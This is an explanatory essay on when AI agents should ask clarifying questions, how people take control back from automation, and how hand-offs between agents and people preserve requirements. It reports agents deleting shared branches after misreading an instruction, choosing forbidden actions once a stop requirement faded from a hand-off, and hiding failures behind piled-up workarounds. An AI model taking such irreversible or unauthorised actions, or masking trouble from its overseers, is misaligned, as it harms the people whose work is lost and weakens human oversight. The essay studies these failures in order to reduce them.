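The rule works only if the agent's estimates are right. An agent that estimates a 2% chance of error when the real chance is 10% will skip the 3-minute question and cause 6 minutes of repair on average. Often the agent makes no estimate because it hasn't detected that anything is missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They gave each task three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or contradictory instructions. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

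| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The test was strict because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would complete only 41% of tasks. But the agents fell far short of 80%, and the best of them resolved 36% of the gaps on the programming tasks.

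Many of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to base its questions on the written task alone. So the builder can't expect an agent to ask all its questions before the meeting starts.

Newer models still often fail to ask about requirements that users leave out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Users left out requirements mainly when they asked for information, yet GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in only 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already stated, and the rest no requirement at all. Some questions about stated requirements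 were probably sensible confirmations, since agents often asked before acting when a user wanted to review the action first.

Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions, and it then completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not been trained on. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results on programming tasks while asking fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1.

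### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule is hard to apply to mistakes that nobody can repair. The builder could replace the repair time in the rule with the time needed to recreate what was lost. If the old "backup" folder holds the only copy of worksheets that took 200 hours to write, a 3-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 1 in 4,000. But neither the agent nor anyone else can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000, where the agent should ask, from one of 1 in 10,000, where it should go ahead without asking.

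A fixed rule to ask before irreversible actions is safer, and it may not require many questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude had limited context.

Agents don't reliably apply such a rule unprompted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. The agents asked more often as it became less clear which file or system the user meant, but not steadily more often as the possible damage grew. The paper suggests that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while an instruction to delete a clearly named folder doesn't, even if the folder is irreplaceable. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar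 case among Anthropic's own staff, in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server.

### Questions that wear people out

The basic rule also doesn't account for how many questions the agent has already asked. Twenty 3-minute questions take an hour, and the builder will probably read the twentieth less carefully than the first. Anthropic calls the same problem with permission prompts "approval fatigue".

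Questions differ in how tiring they are. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore gave each one a cost:

**cost of a question = 1 + difficulty of reading it + how avoidable it was**

The last two terms each run from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their judgements, mainly because of the avoidable questions. Question length predicted their judgements little better than chance.

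The researchers then limited how many questions agents could ask in simulated customer-service conversations. Eight models took part, including GPT-6 Astra.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

These limits suit a busy user better than a patient one. Limiting the agent to one question saves nearly three quarters of the user's attention but halves what the agent gains by asking.

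Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the basic rule, in which the agent asked only if it expected to learn enough to justify interrupting the user. This did not reduce the demand on the user's attention, and agents did slightly worse at the task than when they asked freely. To follow this rule well, an agent must accurately estimate how useful an answer will be, and these agents apparently couldn't. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers worked better, reducing the demand on attention by a further 13% under the same limits with little loss in performance.

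Models differed widely in how many questions they asked and how much they gained from asking. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and raised its score by 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and raised its score by 31.9. In a shopping task, finding out too little was a bigger problem than asking too much. Customers kept about seven requirements to themselves, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. All the users were simulated and could not get tired, so the study is better evidence about which questions are wasteful than about how soon a real person stops reading them.

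### Several questions at once

An agent can save the builder's attention by grouping its questions. If each interruption takes 2 minutes of the builder's time and each answer takes 1 more, five separate questions take 15 minutes and a group of five takes 7. But *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that grouping may delay an urgent decision. An agent could leave a question about fonts for the next group, but it should ask straight away about a missing password that has stopped all its work.

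When several agents share one person, the order in which that person answers their questions matters too. Wang and colleagues show that an agent can't work out its question's priority from its own task alone. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't find the answer. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

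A policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The policy assumes that every answer is correct and that the system has each search's true probability of success, which today's agents seldom have.

### Asking at the right time

A misunderstanding takes more effort to repair as work builds on it, so asking a question becomes less useful as the job goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They removed a piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at a fixed point in the work. The agent couldn't ask for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal itself.

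| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks with online tools | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start used up a large share of them. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

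In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair results, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a task still did much better than those that never learned it. This contradicts the conclusion in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The figures are noisy because each column is based on only about 20 combinations of model and task. The safest reading is that an agent should check the goal within its first few actions, but that a late question can still be worth asking.

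On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. Each model did 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, starting about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are old, but the method would work just as well on their successors.

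### What happens in real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which includes about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, shows how often agents ask questions and people interrupt them in real use. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic also reports in the body of the study that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

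Claude Code evidently stops more often on harder tasks, as the basic rule would require if those tasks contain more doubtful assumptions. But Anthropic acknowledges it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its reasons for stopping are more informative than the number of stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
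| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, people supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked.

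People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

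That explanation is reasonable, but the data don't establish it. Experienced users may give the agent harder jobs, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group differs from the new group in more than practice. The default settings at the time also required approval for each action, and some users may just have taken a while to change them. Even so, the figures count against the idea that people who stop approving each action have stopped paying attention.

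Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are able to step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs with fewer interruptions, but the evidence on tired approvers supports its advice against requiring approval for every action. Relying on people to step in works only if they learn of trouble in time.

### Why a fixed alarm comes too early or too late

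Automation can hide a growing problem, such as ice on an aircraft's wings. When more ice forms on one wing than on the other, the aircraft tends to roll towards the heavier, less efficient wing. The autopilot corrects for this, so the aircraft flies level and the pilots, whose hands are off the controls, feel nothing unusual. The correction grows as more ice forms, until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. Without its correction, the aircraft rolls, and the crew have to recover it before they have worked out what is wrong.

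An alarm could warn the crew before the autopilot reaches its maximum correction and disconnects, but somebody has to choose the level of correction at which the alarm sounds. The amount of warning the crew get also depends on how fast the ice builds up.

| Growth of the correction | Notice from an alarm at 8 units | Notice from an alarm at 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units a minute | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
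| 4 units a minute | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

No single alarm level works for both slow and fast icing. The alarm at 8 units is fine for slow icing but nearly useless for fast icing. The alarm at 2 units gives more notice, but ordinary turbulence might set it off several times a flight, and the crew would learn to ignore it.

A better alarm would estimate how long the autopilot can keep going and compare that with how long the crew need. If they need 5 minutes, the alarm would sound at 9 units if the correction is growing slowly, but as soon as the trend is clear if it is growing fast. The cockpit could also always show how much correction the autopilot is applying. A pilot who sees it climb from 1 unit to 4 can look for ice without waiting for an alarm, and take over while the aircraft is still easy to fly.

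A coding agent can hide trouble in much the same way by adding a workaround each time a test fails. After forty workarounds, it runs out of ideas and asks the builder for help with a program that has become very hard to understand. If it had sent a message after the third workaround in the same file, the builder would have had a much simpler problem. But a rule to ask after three failures is still a fixed threshold, and it would be too late if the first failure had already damaged the only copy of a file.

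### Taking back the wheel

A *take-over* is a hand-off in which a person takes live control from an automated system. This happens every day in cars that partly drive themselves. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road continuously. At Level 3, the car also monitors its surroundings, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted.

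For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned such a car for at least six months. Some found the take-overs predictable. One said that the car gave up control only when it lacked the information it needed, such as a clear view of the road.

Other drivers found these handovers frightening because, as with icing, the car tended to return control when driving became difficult. One driver described it doing so at road works, where the lane markings had disappeared. Another said it would do so on a sharp bend in a country road because it couldn't see round the corner, and that an inattentive driver could go off a cliff. This driver coped by staying ready to grab the wheel at every moment and found this exhausting, which defeats much of the purpose of the automation.

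Some drivers took over by accident when they touched the brake out of habit or gripped the wheel too firmly, which switched the system off. One of them said "Oh, I didn't want it" about the control he had just received.

These accidental take-overs show why response speed is a poor measure of safety. A driver who brushes the brake takes over instantly, but without meaning to or having a plan. Even a driver who takes over deliberately can do so well before understanding the situation. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second. If a driver grips the wheel 2 seconds after a warning but needs 6 seconds to realise that the lane ahead is closed, the car travels about 125 metres under the driver's control before the driver knows what to do. A test that measured only the time until the driver touched the wheel would record a good result. It should also record whether the driver checked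 the mirrors, chose a safe lane and avoided braking harder than necessary.

The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Twelve of the 16 participants drove Teslas, 13 were men, and many were probably very interested in the technology, since Perry and Ammari recruited through social media and at charging stations. The study also relied on drivers' memories and did not measure how long a take-over took.

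An operator who takes over from a coding agent usually has more time, but there is the same gap between being able to reply and understanding the situation. They can type a reply seconds after the agent stops and still need half an hour to understand the state of the program. How quickly they catch up depends partly on the record the agent passes on.

### A model of when control should switch

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculates when a person should take over from a machine, in much the same way as the basic rule. At each moment, its model predicts the total future loss if the machine stays in control and if the person takes over. The difference is how much a take-over would reduce the loss. The model weighs this reduction against the effort of taking over, and accounts for the chance that a person who should step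 in actually does.

**the person should step in if expected saving > effort of taking over / chance of stepping in**

Suppose taking over requires 3 units of effort from the person. If the person is attentive and has a 75% chance of stepping in, the machine hands over control only when their stepping in would save more than 4 units. If the person is tired or trusting and has a 25% chance, the saving has to exceed 12 units, so the machine stays in control until things are much worse.

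The machine can also request the switch, which guarantees it but adds a cost. If the request costs 2 units, an agreed switch costs 5 in total and is worthwhile once the saving exceeds 5. The machine should therefore ask the inattentive person long before the saving reaches 12, but it can leave the decision to the attentive person until the saving reaches 8. An agent that knew its builder was in a meeting would have the same reason to ask sooner.

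Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a set height.

| Who controlled the drone | Total cost | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine throughout | 45.6 | 0% |
| The person throughout | 43.2 | 100% |
| The person whenever the error passed a fixed threshold | 55.3 | 41% |
| Whoever the model chose | 40.5 | 56% |

The fixed threshold did worse than never switching, because it didn't account for the drawbacks of switching or whether the person was likely to respond. The paper reports only one threshold, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

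The model's advantage depends on generous assumptions. It was given every cost in advance, and the probability that the person would step in at each stage. A second control program played the person and flew with full skill from the instant it took over. Real drivers and pilots need time to understand the situation they are taking over, and the model can include that delay only as part of a fixed cost. If the delay grows while the machine masks a problem, the best moment to switch comes earlier than the model predicts.

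Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, also consider the agent's recent errors when deciding who should have control. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the result may mislead it again. In two collections of agent logs, they predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. In their model, a run of recent errors is therefore a reason for the person to take back control until the risk has fallen. They tested this policy only on synthetic data.

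The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly. A driver usually does, but a builder in a meeting doesn't see the agent edit the wrong file. For unattended work, the agent or a separate monitor would have to detect errors and alert the builder, but an agent that has misread a test may not detect its own error.

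## What must a hand-off of information preserve?

Anyone who takes over unfinished work from a person or an agent depends on the record they left. Hospitals face this problem at every change of shift. A doctor starting a night shift has more patients, does not know most of them, and gets less supervision from senior doctors, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out. Medical researchers have measured how much harm a better hand-off can prevent, but researchers studying agents have barely begun to do so.

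### Handing over a patient

I-PASS is a structure that doctors use, aloud and in writing, to hand over each patient. Its letters stand for five parts:

1. *Illness severity*: how sick the patient is.
2. *Patient summary*: why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the current plan.
3. *Action list*: what the next doctor has to do.
4. *Situation awareness and contingency plans*: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
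5. *Synthesis by receiver*: the next doctor's own restatement of what they have heard.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's units in nine hospitals. They recorded errors for six months at each hospital, spent six months introducing it, and then recorded errors for another six. The doctors attended a workshop, practised in role play and received feedback from senior colleagues who watched them. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

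| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer harmful event for every 70 admissions. The doctors' spoken hand-offs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

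The trial compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes over those 18 months may have helped. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the later patients were healthier. Hand-offs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly. Because each hospital adopted the whole package, the trial can't show which part prevented the errors.

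*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project that introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, many of them treating adults. Doctors reported 47% fewer harmful events caused by bad hand-offs. This evidence is weaker because it depends on reports from doctors who knew about the programme, and about four in ten did not respond. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in hand-offs, although statisticians with no stake in it did the analysis.

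A better hand-off doesn't always produce a measurable benefit for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of nine measures of hand-off quality were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides hand-offs, so the effect may have been too small to detect.

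### Why the receiver has to speak

Suppose the day doctor tells the night doctor to take blood for testing and then start antibiotics if a child's temperature rises above 38.5°C. The night doctor replies, "So if she gets a fever, I start antibiotics and send off some blood." The reply includes both steps but reverses them, which matters because antibiotics can stop bacteria from growing in the sample. The day doctor can correct this in a few seconds. If the night doctor had only nodded, neither would have noticed the mistake.

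This is a compact form of grounding, but doctors often do it badly without training. At the 32 hospitals, observers rated the receiver's restatement as very good or excellent in 31% of cases before the programme and 83% afterwards.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three customer-service systems in which an AI agent can hand over to a person: Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. Each can give the human representative the earlier conversation or a summary of it, but the paper found no evidence that any of them checks whether the representative has understood it. Such a check would be excessive for a question about opening hours, but more useful if the agent had already promised the customer a refund.

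### When a requirement stops binding

A hand-off can mention everything important and still mislead the person or agent who receives it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to send out a summary for a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. A reviewer notices this, but the hand-off no longer presents the missing approval as a reason to stop. It describes the approval as a formality that can wait until afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

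Sun and colleagues tested how often this happens, using invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each test had three stages:

1. A model with the full record identified the condition that blocked an action.
2. A model wrote a hand-off under particular instructions, for example to shorten the record or fit it into an existing plan.
3. A separate model chose an action from a list. It could read the hand-off but not the full policy.

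The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The first stage identified the block correctly in every run, and the permissions never changed, so any loss happened in the hand-off.

| What happened to the requirement in the hand-off | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
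| Shortened in a format meant to preserve its parts | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left for somebody later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Described repeatedly as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The 97.2% represents 70 of 72 hand-offs. The name of whoever could give approval disappeared or weakened in 89% of them, and the instruction to stop in 86%. Repeated rewriting could cause such losses. If each of four details had an independent 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, all four would survive one rewrite 81% of the time, but three rewrites only 54% of the time.

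However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. A single model response simulated the whole chain, and the compression conditions also differed in format and in how they described the task. The third row suggests that shortening does much less damage when the writer has to keep certain fields.

Losing more requirements didn't always lead to more forbidden actions. Leaving approval for someone to give later weakened fewer requirements than compression over several steps, but led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a vague record still gives the next agent some reason to be careful, while one that assigns the problem to somebody else gives it a reason to go ahead.

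The builder of the worksheet generator could easily run into this. Suppose they tell the agent not to delete the "backup" folder until a teacher, Ms Okafor, confirms that she has her own copies. After a long run, the agent's summary of its own history reads "backup folder: Ms Okafor to confirm copies". The agent then starts tidying up using only this summary, which mentions Ms Okafor's confirmation but omits the instruction to wait for it before deleting the folder.

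### The four-field record

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair damaged hand-offs. They restored four pieces of information:

- *stop status*, meaning that the action must not go ahead at present;
- the *unmet condition* that would allow it;
- the *responsible person* who can settle the matter;
- the *permitted fallback*, or what the agent may do in the meantime.

They took 64 damaged hand-offs and gave each to two setups of the acting model, making 128 runs for each version of the repair.

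| What the researchers restored | Next agent recognised the block | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the responsible person | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the permitted fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status accounted for most of the immediate effect. In a separate comparison with newly written hand-offs, restoring it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, whereas restoring the unmet condition alone cut them only to 73.4%. An agent may treat "security approval is missing" as one more fact about the job unless the hand-off also states what that fact means for its next action, such as "do not send."

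Whenever the researchers restored the fallback as part of the repair, they also replaced the hand-off's recommended action, so the next agent might have just followed the new recommendation. But forbidden actions also fell to zero when the repair left out the fallback and kept the old recommendation, so the new recommendation can't fully explain the drop.

The other three fields matter after the agent has stopped. An agent told only to stop doesn't know what would let it start again, whom to ask or what it can usefully do while it waits. It may have to interrupt its operator to find out, or stay idle after the approval has arrived.

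An agent can also act correctly on a defective record. When the researchers told the acting model to check for visible authorisation, without changing the text of the same 64 hand-offs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the hand-offs were still defective. Anyone who judged the system only by its final actions would have found almost nothing wrong, but the defects would cause trouble if another agent used the same hand-offs without the extra check.

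The 85.2% figure shows how a damaged record affects a model that has been told to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. It does not estimate how often agents break rules in offices. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one version of DS-V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of runs. The finding that hand-offs lose the force of a requirement is better supported, because five other models judged a sample of 240 hand-offs without knowing how they had been produced and largely agreed with the original scoring.

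### When more history makes things worse

One remedy for summaries that lose requirements is to pass on everything. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching models partway through 500 real software repair tasks. Each switch was between a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol). Developers often make such switches, moving to a stronger model when the first one struggles or to a cheaper one once the hard thinking is done.

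The second model always received the original task and the files as the first had left them. The researchers varied how much it saw of the first model's history, meaning its reasoning, commands and results. They made the switch at seven different points, and the table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged across those points.

| What the second model received | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
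|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| No history | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *Weaker model working alone* | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| *Stronger model working alone* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the weaker model's full history, the stronger Claude model solved 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Working alone from the start, it solved 79.2% at $0.72. Discarding the weaker model's work and starting again would have cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work. The stronger model had to process the full history at every step, which made each step 2.2 times as expensive as with a summary written by the weaker model.

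Dropping the history helped stronger models that took over from weaker ones, by 3 percentage points for Claude and 12 for GPT, as a weaker model's wrong turns can mislead its successor. Weaker models taking over from stronger ones can use the earlier reasoning as a guide, and they did about 5 points worse without it in each family. The weaker Claude model also took 1.6 times as many steps with no history as with a summary, presumably because it had to work things out again.

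Dropping the history may also have helped because the second model was then told, in a short message, that a previous agent had worked on the task. When it received the full history, it was not told that another model had written it. The stronger model may have been more willing to question work it knew was not its own. A fairer test would add the same message to the full history. Each task also had only one run in each condition, so the small differences between the summaries mean little.

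Dropping the history was safe only because the original task contained all the requirements. Ganz and colleagues also ran tests in which a user revealed the requirements over several turns. In those tests, they passed on only the full history. The stronger Claude model closed 86% of the gap between the two models' scores, compared with 47% in the software tasks. Without the history, that model would have lost every requirement the user had mentioned before the switch.

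*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that depend heavily on earlier decisions, such as keeping a customer's chosen plan after the customer changes region. Given the full history, GPT-5.4 satisfied every requirement in 57.9% of the 739 tasks. It did so in 52.1% when given a structured record of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, and in 42.8% when given a prose summary limited to the same length. The structured record's advantage over the summary may come partly from extra information given to the record's writer, but a smaller advantage remained in tasks where this did not apply.

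More history helped in these tasks because it contained decisions that the next model had to follow. In the software tasks, much of the history was a weaker model's attempt to find a solution. A hand-off should therefore keep decisions, requirements and findings, even when it leaves out the reasoning and failed attempts. How much reasoning to include depends on the recipient. Li and colleagues tested six receiving models, and the structured record beat a transcript of recent messages for all six on only 48 of the 739 tasks.

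An accurate record doesn't guarantee the right action. In one task, the record showed that an earlier agent had already updated a delivery address, but two of the six models updated it again. There were only two such repetitions in the 114 runs where the structured record clearly showed the completed update, but the error would matter more if the repeated action were a payment.

### What changes when a person is involved?

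Sun et al. and Ganz et al. studied work passed from one AI agent to another. No person wrote or received a hand-off in either study, so the percentages don't apply directly to hand-offs between an operator and an agent.

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) collected hand-offs from 13 students playing a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients on a simulated hospital floor. After 10 minutes, with an unrelated memory task halfway through, the students had to stop and write a report for somebody who would continue. The system logged which rooms they visited and what they delivered, but not what the characters told them.

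The researchers' system combined each report with the log by matching facts from the two sources, marking conflicts and removing needs that a later event had met. If a report listed medicine as a patient's need but the log recorded a later delivery, the final hand-off omitted that need. The researchers estimated that the combined version would save the next player more searching than either source alone. A language model given both sources without this matching step produced reports that were about as useful but contained substantially more misinformation.

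The students also wrote down strategies and advice, which no log contained. An agent that takes over from a builder lacks the same kind of information, because the project's files show what the builder changed but not why, or what the builder planned to do next. The game exaggerates the value of combining the sources, because the researchers deliberately kept the characters' dialogue out of the log. The researchers also estimated how useful each report would be instead of watching anyone use it.

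*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model's notes about patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. In a study of 1,600 patient records, the model's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while doctors' notes scored 4.36 and 4.50. The evaluation found no critical safety risks in the model's notes. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap may well have closed. The study rated the notes but did not measure what the next doctor understood or did.

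Sun and colleagues' main lesson probably applies to people too. A builder who reads that an approval is "a formality" has little more reason to stop than an agent does, although the builder might remember the policy or phone someone. A clear stop status takes only a few words, so it is worth including whether the reader is a person or an agent.

The lesson from Ganz and colleagues is harder to apply because the builder may know far more than the agent about what teachers need and far less about the export code, so neither is simply the stronger party. People also have a different reason to avoid a full history, since they have to read it. A long log may do no harm if the builder can ignore it, but it is a poor substitute for a hand-off.

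Read-backs also need some adjustment. As with the duplicate questions, the builder should ask the agent what it plans to change and what it will leave alone, then compare the answer with what it does.

### Two worked notes

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) gives an example of a hand-off between coding agents that separates two kinds of information. The first part lists what the system recorded, such as changed files and the latest test result. The second is the previous agent's account, including its uncertainties and recommendations. The notes below borrow that separation, the four-field record, and the contingency plans and read-back from I-PASS.

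The builder has started to reorganise the worksheets and wants the agent to finish:

> Put every worksheet in a folder for its school year, so that teachers can find it without searching. I have moved Years 3 and 4 and opened every file to check it. I haven't started on Years 5 and 6, so move Year 5 next, then Year 6. **Do not delete, move or rename anything in the "backup" folder until Ms Okafor confirms that she has her own copies of last year's worksheets. She has not confirmed this yet, and only she can. Meanwhile, you may copy files out of "backup". Keep these bold sentences word for word in any summary you write.** If two worksheets have the same name, keep both and add the date to the newer one. If a file won't open, leave it where it is and list it for me. Before you start, tell me what you will change first, what you will leave alone, and what would have to happen before you could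 change that.

The agent might reply that it will start with Year 5 and clear out "backup" once it has copied everything. The builder can then explain that copying the files doesn't meet the condition, and that Ms Okafor still has to confirm. Without the last line of the note, the builder might have discovered the misunderstanding only after the agent had emptied the folder.

The note leaves out the afternoon the builder spent trying to sort the worksheets by topic. A capable agent doesn't need that history, and reading it could lead the agent to waste time on the same idea. For a weaker agent, the builder might add an example of how they moved one Year 4 worksheet.

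When the agent hands the work back, it could write:

> Years 5 and 6 are in their new folders, except for 12 worksheets that need a decision from you. **Nothing in the "backup" folder should be deleted, moved or renamed until Ms Okafor confirms that she has her own copies of last year's worksheets.** She hasn't confirmed this yet, and only she can. Meanwhile, teachers can use the 31 files I copied out of "backup". According to the file log, I moved 214 worksheets, left 12 in place and deleted none, and all 214 opened correctly after the move. My guess is that the 12 are unfinished drafts, because none of them has an answer key, but I haven't checked. If a teacher can't find a worksheet, you can look up its old name in "moved.csv", which gives the new location. Which of the 12 should I move? What should I do if another teacher says we can delete "backup"?

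The builder can check the figures against the log and knows the remark about drafts is a guess. The note repeats the stop status, even though the builder wrote it, because the builder may have forgotten it or may pass the note to a colleague.

The last question serves as the builder's read-back. If the agent had asked "Shall I continue?", the builder could have said yes without reading the note. If the builder answers that another teacher's word is good enough, the agent can point out that only Ms Okafor can settle the matter. Asking such a question after every job would soon become tiresome, but this one is worth the builder's time because the folder may hold the only copy of last year's worksheets.
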